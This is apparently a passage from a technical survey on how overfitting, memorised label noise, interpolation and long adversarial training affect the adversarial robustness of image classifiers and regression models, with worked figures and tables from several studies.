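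The distances tended to grow in the terminal phase, and Papyan and colleagues say that most of the improvement in robustness occurred then. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the median gain over the 21 combinations was 0.0252. The mean gain was almost ten times as large, at 0.2452, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest, and the median is the better guide to a typical network.

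Assuming a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 27.7, as it would if every value were 0.5, this gain of 0.0252 is a pixel distance of 0.70. Papyan and colleagues standardised their images before training, and if they also measured the changes on that scale, the distance is closer to 0.35. Either distance would be large next to 0.195, the average CW distance that Weng and colleagues found for a small CIFAR-10 network. But the median covers datasets as different as MNIST and ImageNet, and the gain on CIFAR-10 alone may have been smaller.

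The measure has two further weaknesses. DeepFool gives an upper bound on each distance, so a rise could partly be due to DeepFool finding less direct routes to the boundary in later snapshots. Also, $r(x_i)$ is the change needed to alter the network's prediction, even if that prediction was already wrong, in which case a larger distance means that the error is harder to change. On STL-10, where the networks reached only 65% to 71% test accuracy, this would apply to roughly 30 of the 100 images.

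Papyan and colleagues relate the gains to neural collapse, a pattern in the last-layer features, which are the numbers the network uses to compute class scores. As training continues, the features of all training images in a class move closer to their average. The class averages become equally distant from one another and as far apart as possible. The network then effectively assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

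This arrangement keeps the classes well separated. With ten classes, and class averages at a distance of 1 from their common centre, any two averages are 1.49 apart and the boundary between them is about 0.75 from each. These distances are between features, but the attacker changes pixels. If a pixel change with an L2 length of 0.1 can shift an image's features by 0.75 towards another class's average, the image is only 0.1 from the boundary in pixel space.

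Neural collapse happens on training images, while the attacks use new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the test-image features of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way. It also describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training set went with worse performance on new data. The growing DeepFool distances are therefore better evidence of a gain in robustness than neural collapse.

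Papyan and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG in place of another component, and their ResNets and DenseNets would normally include it. If distances grew in these networks, batch normalisation does not prevent every late gain in robustness. It may only prevent the much larger gain that Humayun and colleagues saw under PGD, or make masking less likely.

### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Stage of training | Networks | Budget or measure | Attack | Robustness |
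|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | while test accuracy rises | small CNN, ResNet, GoogleNet | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | six gradient-based attacks | falls by 30–50 points |
| Humayun and colleagues | up to 200,000 steps | ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 0.03 to 0.20 | ten-step PGD, with an AutoAttack check | rises late, almost to clean accuracy |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | long after test accuracy levels off | ResNet18 without batch normalisation, ViT Tiny | 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 | short AutoAttack | rises late |
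| Papyan and colleagues | after zero training error, up to 350 epochs | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | relative L2 distance | DeepFool on 100 images | median gain of 0.0252 |

A single network could show both trends. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 might drop toward zero while it learns, and the decision boundary might then move slightly farther from the images after interpolation. If the L2 distance to the boundary grew from 0.2 to 0.3, that 50% gain would probably not show up in robust accuracy at 8/255, because an attacker there can make changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74.

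The early decline in robustness is better established than the late gain. It appeared in three architectures, and the most likely fault in the attacks would have hidden it rather than produced it. A modest late gain is plausible because it appeared under both DeepFool and AutoAttack, and neither relies only on the cross-entropy gradient. The evidence for near-complete robustness at 8/255 or above is weak. A good test would be to run CW or FAB on every snapshot of the ResNet18 without batch normalisation and report the median distance and the typical logit margin.

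None of these experiments tested heavy overfitting. In Papyan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and STL-10 networks, test accuracy rose slightly during the terminal phase, by between 0.05 and 3 points. In Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18, it had levelled off before the late rise in robustness. These networks interpolated their training data and trained for a long time without losing accuracy on new images, so a loss of generalisation does not explain why they became harder to fool.

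## Does memorising the training labels make a classifier easier to fool?

Papyan and colleagues saw the decision boundary move slightly away from test images after their networks had fitted nearly every training label, so memorising labels does not by itself make a classifier easier to fool. The danger comes from wrong labels. A network that fits a wrong label misclassifies that training image, and an attacker may be able to push nearby test images into the same mistake. Experiments with artificial label noise show a large effect, but the mistakes people make when labelling photographs seem to do much less harm.

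### The case for a tight fit

Pedraza and colleagues' claim that overfitting protects a network against adversarial images has some intuitive appeal. An adversarial image lies close to a test image, which presumably resembles some training image. A network that fits its training images very tightly should also classify nearby images correctly, including the adversarial one.

Suppose that a test image $x$ lies at a distance $a$ from a training image $z$ of the same class, and that the network gives the label of $z$ to everything within a distance $R$ of it. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can get no further than $a + \epsilon$ from $z$, so every attack fails if

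$$a + \epsilon \le R$$

With $a = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the test image is safe if $R$ is 4, but may not be if $R$ is 3.2. The argument therefore holds only if the labels are correct, the training data is dense enough to keep $a$ small, and the fit extends well beyond each training image.

Most training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are correct, but Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found some wrong ones in each dataset. Networks trained in the standard way had fitted these wrong labels.

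The sparsity of training points is a bigger problem. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that if $1.01^d$ training points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, then with high probability an attacker with an L2 budget below 1/4 cannot reach any of them from a typical test point. For $d = 3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, that is about 19 trillion training points. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and CIFAR-10 contains some nearly identical training and test images, but a typical test image probably has no training image within 8/255 in every colour value.

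The last premise fails as a matter of logic, because fitting the training set determines a classifier's answers only at the training images. A classifier could have zero training error and be wrong on every other image. Real networks are much better than that, but Sanyal and colleagues found that their fit often does not extend far from the training points. They trained small networks on points in a plane, grouped into circles of different sizes, each with a single label. Under standard training, the networks classified every circle correctly, but the decision boundary ran very close to many of them. In a similar test, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, was much more robust than the networks. The argument for overfitting relies on training producing a classifier much like the nearest-neighbour one, which standard training did not do.

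### What a wrong label does

Memorising a wrong label can make a classifier easier to fool. If a mislabelled training image $z$ lies within the attacker's perturbation budget of a test image $x$, the attacker can submit $z$ instead of $x$. A network that has memorised the wrong label for $z$ will return it, whatever the network's architecture.

Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels, $m$ the number of training images, and $p$ the probability that a random training image falls within reach of a given test image. If wrong labels strike at random, the probability that at least one mislabelled training image is within reach is

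$$1 - (1 - \eta p)^m$$

| Wrong labels ($\eta$) | Within reach ($p$) | 5,000 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

When a classifier memorises wrong labels, more training data makes it easier to fool, because each additional image could be mislabelled and lie close to a given input. A classifier that did not fit the wrong labels would not have this problem.

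The value $p = 0.001$ is hypothetical and surely far too high for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It would give each test image an average of 50 training images that match it to within 8 steps in all 3,072 colour values. The share of test images exposed also depends on how $p$ varies between them. If $p$ were 0.01 for a tenth of the test images and zero for the rest, the average would still be 0.001, but with 50,000 training images and 1% wrong labels, only about 10% of test images would be exposed, instead of the 39% expected if $p$ were the same for all of them.

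Sanyal and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose that $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c_1$ of the data, that each ball contains at least $c_2/k$ of it, and that no ball mixes the classes. If somebody flips each training label with probability $\eta$, and

$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2} \ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2\rho$. With 100 balls, $c_1 = c_2 = 0.9$, 1% wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 84,000 training images. Almost every ball then contains a mislabelled image, and any two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart.

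Photographs may not come in dense balls of a single class, so Paleka and Sanyal removed both assumptions. Their version applies to any data distribution. It uses the covering number $N$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover a chosen region. If the region contains a share $\mu$ of the data and

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\eta} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then any classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least $\mu/4$ at budget $\rho$, again with probability $1-\delta$. The generality has a price. With the same figures as before, the theorem needs about 737,000 images and guarantees a robust error of only 22.5%.

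The theorem requires far more training images than real datasets contain. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering the whole space of 784-pixel MNIST images would take a training set of around $10^{784}$ images at a perturbation budget of 0.2. A more careful count gives about $10^{548}$ balls, which is still far too many. A smaller region can have a lower covering number, but nobody has found one for MNIST or CIFAR-10 that brings the required training set close to the dataset's actual size. A better proof could not solve this problem without further assumptions. On the sphere with $1.01^d$ training points, Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier that fits all the wrong labels and still resists nearly every attack, because almost no test point is near a training point.

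### Why the measured effect is larger

Experiments still show that label noise harms networks at ordinary sample sizes. Sanyal and colleagues first built a toy dataset of 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a fully connected network on the data, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 64/255.

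When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each class were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With stronger pixel noise, it fitted every label and its robust error rose. For some noise rates, test error stayed close to zero while robust error jumped, so testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

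After 20 training steps, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the wrong ones, and attacks found relatively few adversarial images. By step 160 it had fitted the wrong labels as well, and adversarial images were much more common. In the network's internal features, most of these images lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the theory predicts.

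A convolutional network showed the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset. As the share of random labels grew, robust error rose sharply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Both experiments used PGD attacks, which may be weaker against the more confident networks that clean labels tend to produce. This could exaggerate the difference in robust error between clean and noisy labels, although it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

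Paleka and Sanyal use later CIFAR-10 results to show that the covering argument cannot explain effects this large. A DenseNet121 had a robust error of about 80% both at a budget of 0.004 with 10% label noise and at a budget of 0.001 with 70% noise. For the theorem to explain this, sevenfold more noise would have to offset a fourfold smaller budget. The data would then have a dimension $k$ with $4^k = 7$, or $k \approx 1.4$, but photographs of ten kinds of object vary in many more ways than that.

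The missing factor is probably inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some ways of fitting the data over others. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate it with data on a line in a plane. Suppose the line is 100 units long, the training set contains five wrong labels and an attacker can move an input by up to 1 unit. A classifier that is wrong only at five isolated points exposes at most 2 units of the line around each, or 10% in total. Another classifier could memorise the same five labels but have error regions that widen just off the line, like the bar of a T, and reach 8 units in both directions. An attacker could then move an input sideways off the line into a bar, so up to 80% of the line would be exposed.

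Photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of possible pixel values, so something similar could happen in image networks. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but have not proved, that label noise makes networks with one hidden layer vulnerable with only a moderate number of samples.

### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

Random label flips are close to the most harmful kind of label noise. Paleka and Sanyal compare them with poisoning, in which an adversary chooses which training examples to mislabel. With twice the attack budget and a training set larger by roughly a logarithmic factor, random flips cause at least half as much robust error as the most damaging poisoning.

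Paleka and Sanyal tested whether human labelling errors, which are not random, harm robustness as much as random ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. They trained ResNet34 networks until they fitted all the labels, then attacked them with PGD at several L-infinity budgets. On both datasets, human errors reduced robustness less than the same number of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

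The probable reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures. Paleka and Sanyal compared memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. The scores were higher for images that people had mislabelled than for CIFAR-10 images in general. An unusual picture has few neighbours, so a wrong label on it puts few test images at risk. In the formula above, $p$ would be close to zero for the mislabelled images.

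The studies of overfitting on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 used the original labels. If human errors in 9% of the labels barely changed robustness, the much rarer errors in the original CIFAR-10 labels are unlikely to explain why standard networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues also stress that removing the wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust.

One study suggests that networks settle for boundaries that are too simple, and that more detailed labels could help. CIFAR-100 has both fine labels and broader ones that group them. A ResNet50 trained on the fine labels, with its scores added up within each group, had a lower robust error on the broad labels than a network trained on them directly, at every perturbation budget tested. Learning a training set in greater detail can therefore go together with better robustness.

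### Good predictions with an exploding adversarial risk

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data exactly but still predicts new data almost as well as possible. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows how such a model can be extremely fragile. They study regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true relationship is linear, $y = x\cdot\theta$ plus noise, and the model is the shortest weight vector $\hat\theta$ that fits all the training data.

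An attacker who may shift the input by an L2 distance $\alpha$ can shift the prediction by as much as $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. Standard risk is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value without noise, and adversarial risk is the same average under the worst shift. They are related by

$$\text{adversarial risk} \;\ge\; \text{standard risk} + \alpha^2 \, \mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2$$

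Adversarial risk can therefore be large even when standard risk is tiny, provided the weight vector is long.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples whose labels contain noise with a variance of 1, and each input includes a million weak features, each with a variance of one millionth. Each example's weak features form a pattern with a squared length of about 1, and the patterns of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a multiple of that example's pattern to its weights, which hardly affects its predictions for the other examples. Doing this for all 100 examples adds weights with a total squared length of about 100.

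A new example's pattern barely overlaps with the old ones, so the weights added by memorising noise increase its expected squared error by only about 0.0001. But an attacker with $\alpha = 0.1$ can align the perturbation with those weights and increase the squared error by at least $0.01 \times 100 = 1$.

Hao and Zhang prove that this gets worse without limit. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, standard risk tends to zero, and adversarial risk divided by $\alpha^2$ tends to infinity. The main assumptions are:

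- The inputs are linear combinations of independent components without heavy tails, and $\theta$ has a finite length and random signs.
- There are far fewer strong directions in the data than training examples, and effectively far more weak ones. Little of the true signal lies in the weak directions.
- The noise variance is much larger than the total variance of the weak directions divided by $n$. In the example above, it is 1 compared with 0.01.

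Without noise, the explosion disappears because the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights $\theta$ and so cannot be longer than $\theta$. Hao and Zhang conclude that the model stays robust. A 2021 result by Donhauser and colleagues appears to conflict with this. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites it as showing that interpolation can hurt robustness even without noise. But Hao and Zhang describe the vulnerability that Donhauser and colleagues found as mild and similar to that of the true function, so interpolation can be somewhat less robust than a regularised fit without being disastrous.

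A natural remedy is ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors. Hao and Zhang show that under further conditions no strength of penalty solves the problem. Roughly, the variances and the true weights must not shrink too quickly from one direction to the next, and the noise must not be too large relative to the signal. Under these conditions, a penalty that keeps adversarial risk under control must make standard risk shrink much more slowly than it does in the unpenalised model, where it tends to zero. Standard risk may still shrink, so the theorem is slightly weaker than Hao and Zhang's summary that both risks cannot be small at once.

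Hao and Zhang extend the explosion result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is so wide that its weights hardly move from their random starting values and a linear approximation around those values describes its training. The theorem requires the number of input dimensions to grow faster than the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 does not fit this condition because it has far more training images than input dimensions. Real image networks also change their internal features substantially during training. The result is therefore better read as a possible mechanism in these networks than as a prediction about them.

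### Can a better way of interpolating avoid the damage?

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that in regression, no other way of fitting the data does better than the shortest weight vector when there are enough training points within the attacker's reach. They assume the true function is smooth, the inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$ fairly evenly, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. A method counts as interpolating if it comes within a tolerance $\delta$ of every training label. They then ask how low the adversarial risk of the best such method can be on the hardest smooth function.

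Close fitting adds a cost to the best achievable risk, and the cost has a simple meaning. The attacker looks at all training points within a distance $r$ of the test point and moves to the one with the largest noise, where the model has to reproduce all but $\delta$ of that noise. The cost depends on $nr^d$, which is roughly the expected number of training points within reach, much like $mp$ in the label-noise calculation:

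- If $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ and $nr^d$ tends to zero, the cost is proportional to $nr^d$.
- Once $nr^d$ stays above a constant, adversarial risk no longer tends to zero, however much data there is.
- If $nr^d$ grows faster than $\log n$, adversarial risk grows without limit, in proportion to $\log(nr^d)$. A model that always predicts zero would eventually do better.

Peng and Yang also find that mild interpolation is harmless, but a model that interpolates in their sense can leave nearly all the noise unfitted. This is because, to be safe at every attack size, the model needs a tolerance that is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about the size of the largest noise value in the whole sample.

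They tested several methods on simulated data with a single input between −2 and 2. The table shows median squared errors over 100 repetitions for one function, with 80 training points:

| Method | Fit to the training labels | No attack | Attack of size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no constraint | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at training points | within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
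| Same, adjusted at training points | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel polynomial | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-weight neural network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods are equally accurate without an attack and differ only in how closely they follow the noise. The nearest-neighbour method, which did well on Sanyal and colleagues' clean toy data, does badly here because it copies the noise in the closest label.

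More data can also hurt the singular-kernel method. On another of the simulated functions, with an attack of size 0.1, going from 80 to 300 training points reduced the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel method's error from 1.233 to 2.246. The error rises because more training points put more spikes within the attacker's reach, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

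For their experiment on real data, they trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, median error without an attack rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack of size 0.1, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1, median error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Error was lowest at epoch 20 under attack and at epoch 30 without one. Long training did less damage when the network had seven input variables instead of two.

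Peng and Yang conclude that networks which interpolate are fundamentally incapable of robustness, but their own formula makes this doubtful for photographs. The critical attack size is of the order of $n^{-1/d}$, which for 50,000 images with 3,072 dimensions comes to 0.996, or nearly the full range from black to white. It would fall to 8/255 only if the data had about three dimensions (ignoring constants). Photographs do not fill the cube evenly, so their effective dimension must be well below 3,072, but three is very low. Also, every label in the regression model is somewhat wrong, whereas nearly all CIFAR-10 labels are exactly right.

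### Stopping before the noise

If networks learn the true pattern before the noise, stopping early should preserve robustness. Hou and colleagues prove a version of this for NTK networks, again in regression. They assume that the true function belongs to a Sobolev space, which limits how rough it can be, with a smoothness $s$ greater than $d/2$. The number of input dimensions $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. Training follows the gradient continuously, so time is a continuous quantity $t$, not a count of epochs. If training stops at

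$$t^* = n^{\frac{d+1}{2s+d}}$$

the network's adversarial risk shrinks at the best rate that any method can achieve. Ordinary training, without any adversarial images, is enough.

Training to the end has the opposite effect. If the noise is Gaussian, the true function is bounded and $nr^d$ tends to infinity, the adversarial risk of the final network is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$. The same bound already holds at any training time after $n^{6/d+1}$. Hou and colleagues also consider a kernel with a narrow spike added, which fits noisy data exactly and still learns the true function when error is measured on unperturbed inputs. Its adversarial risk grows in the same way, so low error on unperturbed inputs does not guarantee robustness.

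The two times are far apart. With $d = 5$, $s = 3$ and $n = 400$, and ignoring constants, the safe stopping time is about 26 and the guaranteed damage begins at about 530,000. The theorems do not determine what happens in between.

Hou and colleagues computed the exact behaviour of idealised NTK networks on simulated data with one and five inputs, and on medical data with ten. In every case, adversarial risk fell and then rose as training continued. The rise was dramatic with one input but levelled off with more. The risk without an attack followed a similar U-shape, so the overfitting was not benign, and part of the rise under attack came from worse prediction overall. They also trained an actual network with 100,000 hidden neurons on ten points. The final function had sharp peaks at the noisy training points, whereas the early-stopped one was smooth.

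These theorems support early stopping for image classifiers when many labels are wrong, as in the toy MNIST experiment. They give much less support for it when labels are clean, because there is little noise to avoid. The slight late gain in Papyan and colleagues' networks is compatible with the theorems, which concern noisy labels and many training points within the attacker's reach.

### Overfitting without losing robustness

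Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that a model can memorise noise and remain robust. They study linear classifiers under adversarial training on two-class data with some flipped labels. The classifiers overfit the noisy training set, yet their ordinary and robust errors both come close to the best possible, as long as the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this compatible with their theorem because the noise level in that setting is low.

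The example with a million weak features shows how both can be true. If we raise only the variance of each weak feature, from one millionth to 0.01, each pattern has a squared length of 10,000. The model can then fit the same noise with much smaller weights, whose squared length drops from 100 to 0.01. The noise affects ordinary predictions as much as before, but an attack with $\alpha = 0.1$ now does about as little harm as the memorised noise does without one. Memorised noise is dangerous only if the attacker's budget is large enough to exploit it, and here that budget is tiny compared with the distance between training examples, which is now a hundred times as large.

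Chen, Cao and Gu's result disproves the claim that memorising wrong labels always destroys robustness. However, it concerns linear models trained against attacks, so it does not extend directly to image networks under standard training.

The answer can also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Robust error normally counts any change in the network's prediction within the budget, even if the altered input belongs to another class. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is at 0, an input lies at 0.1 and the budget is 0.3. An attacker can move the input to −0.2, where the other class is correct. A perfect classifier changes its prediction there, and the usual measure counts this as a failure. A consistent attack may use only perturbations that leave the true class unchanged, so it could not cross 0 and the perfect classifier would pass.

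*On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) studies this distinction for linear classifiers with many input dimensions. As the number of parameters grows relative to the amount of data, consistent attacks succeed more often, while another measure of robust error falls. A study could therefore report either trend from the same models, depending on the measure it used. The choice of measure should matter little for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because a change that small almost never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The result also concerns larger models, not longer training.

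## Why does long adversarial training lower robustness on new images?

Under standard training, fitting correctly labelled images seems to do little harm to robustness and may even help slightly. But long adversarial training leads to robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on new ones. Several groups have reproduced the effect since Rice and colleagues described it in 2020, but they disagree about the cause. There are at least four explanations, and each is linked to a remedy that works, so a remedy's success is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

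### The size of the effect

Rice and colleagues trained networks against ten-step PGD and tested them with the same attack throughout training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. In the table, the best figure is the lowest robust test error of any snapshot, and the final figure is the average robust test error over the last five epochs.

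| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
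| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | L2, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for L-infinity come from a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer. The test set has 10,000 images, so a rise of 8.2 points means the final network misclassifies about 820 more attacked images than the best snapshot does.

The ImageNet figures need more caution. For these, Rice and colleagues continued training published networks at a low learning rate instead of starting from scratch. The errors also fluctuated from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points in the final L-infinity figure. The paper gives the L2 budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The training attack took seven steps of length 0.5, which fits only a budget of 3.

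Robust overfitting does not always increase error on unmodified images. In the main CIFAR-10 run, ordinary test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best snapshot to 13.4% at the end. Someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would have concluded that the extra training helped. But in the L-infinity run on ImageNet, ordinary error rose from 37.0% to 50.5%.

Choosing the snapshot with the lowest test error slightly underestimates its error on new images. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a snapshot of a smaller network, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the snapshot that did best on the test images.

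The effect also appears under a strong attack, so it is not an artefact of a weak one. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and found that robust accuracy fell from 47.7% at the best snapshot to 41.8% at the end of training. With ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, it fell from 52.6% to 44.9%.

### How a stopping point looked like progress

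The discovery changed how researchers read earlier results. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on its attacked version. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like an improvement over plain adversarial training. But that figure came from a snapshot taken soon after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same architecture and attack, had a robust error of 42.3%.

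Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match nearly all the gains from newer algorithms up to 2020, though the match may not be exact. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the best snapshots from TRADES and standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. TRADES was ahead by 0.6 points on a small ResNet and 0.8 on a wide one, far less than the robustness lost by training too long.

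### The learning rate

On CIFAR-10, robust test error drops sharply when the learning rate does, then starts to rise. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules to test whether the sudden drop in learning rate caused the rise. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs, and others followed a straight line, a cosine curve or a single rise and fall. The error curves were smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none of these schedules reached as low an error as the one with a sudden drop.

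Larger drops in the learning rate also led to a lower best robust error. Starting from a rate of 0.1, a ResNet-18 reached a best robust error of 49.3% when the rate fell to 0.05 at epoch 100, 46.7% when it fell to 0.01 and 46.0% when it fell to 0.006. In every case, the error rose afterwards. The lower rate therefore allows the network to reach its best robustness and then to lose some of it.

Robust overfitting can also begin without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training started at a rate of 0.01, and robust test error began to rise before the first drop. With the L2 attack, the rise began after nine epochs. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already low enough for robust overfitting to begin.

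### Larger networks and double descent

As a deep network grows, its test error often falls, rises for a while, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Classical statistics suggests that models with more parameters should overfit more. Longer training can also be seen as making a model more complex, so one might expect the error to come back down if training continued.

Rice and colleagues found that size and training time have different effects. They trained Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and saw double descent in robust test error as width increased. Unlike in standard training, the second fall began well before the networks were large enough to fit all the attacked training images. But at every width, robust error was higher at the end of training than at the best snapshot:

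| Width factor | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width lowered both errors and narrowed the gap between them from 8.2 to 7.0 points. A large network trained for too long is still worse than one half as wide whose training was stopped in time.

### Confident labels for uncertain images

The first explanation concerns the training targets. Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. Dong and colleagues argue that these targets are too confident for some attacked images. If a photograph of a cat already looks somewhat like a dog, the worst perturbation within the budget may make it so ambiguous that a good classifier would not strongly favour either class. A target of 100% "cat" then acts like a noisy label, even though the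 original photograph was labelled correctly. According to Dong and colleagues, the network first learns the easy images, then memorises these unsuitable targets and becomes less robust on new images.

Dong and colleagues give two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where attacked images stay less ambiguous. The second is that largely the same images were difficult for two separately trained networks. When the training images were ranked by their loss under attack, the two networks' rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means that about 92% of all pairs of images were in the same order in both. Difficulty therefore seems to be mostly a property of the image, but this does not show that memorising difficult images lowers robustness on new ones.

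Their remedy, temporal ensembling, discourages sudden confidence. For each training image $x_i$, the procedure keeps a running average of the network's past predictions:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

It then adds to the loss 30 times the squared difference between this average and the prediction on the attacked image. Suppose there are two classes and the average gives 60% to the correct one. Raising the prediction on the attacked image from 60% to 100% would lower the cross-entropy loss by 0.51, but the penalty would rise from 0 to $30 \times (0.4^2 + 0.4^2) = 9.6$. The penalty therefore discourages sudden jumps in confidence.

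With this penalty, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 50.6% at the best snapshot to 49.6% at the end, compared with a fall of 5.9 points without it. But besides softening the labels, the penalty slows every change in the network's predictions. Label smoothing tests the effect of softer labels more directly, because it only replaces the one-hot target with one that gives a little probability to every class. In the same experiments, it reduced the fall only from 5.9 to 4.6 points. This is some evidence against the explanation, although uniform smoothing is a crude correction if only some images need softer labels.

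### Images that have become too easy

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, instead attribute the damage to attacked images on which the network already has a small loss. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, some attacks no longer challenge it, and continuing to fit those images makes it less robust on new ones.

One study tested which images cause robust overfitting by removing some from the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting still occurred in runs that dropped images with a large loss from epoch 100 onward, just before the overfitting normally starts. It disappeared in runs that dropped images with a small loss from the start of training. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning-rate drop.

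Given this last detail, the two explanations are closer than Yu and colleagues suggest. If the network had memorised an image, we would expect that image's loss to be large before the drop and small afterwards. Leaving images out once their loss is small also amounts to early stopping for each image separately. It shows that fitting these images further does harm, but they may be good training material up to that point.

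The result for large-loss images is harder to reconcile with the first explanation, which predicts that leaving out the hardest images should help. But there is some evidence that it does help. Dong and colleagues tried co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other to filter out noisy labels, and the fall in AutoAttack accuracy shrank to 1.1 points. This isn't the same intervention as dropping large-loss images at epoch 100, because co-teaching filters images throughout training and involves a second network.

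Yu and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the small-loss images without fitting them so closely. They set a minimum loss of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class. An image therefore counts as small-loss even if the network gives 70% to the wrong classes. The simpler method multiplies the loss of each such image until it reaches the minimum, which is like using a higher learning rate for that image. The other method temporarily changes the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on these images, then computes the training gradient at the changed weights.

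| Method | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.3% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| Loss scaling | 56.9% | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.5% | 57.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

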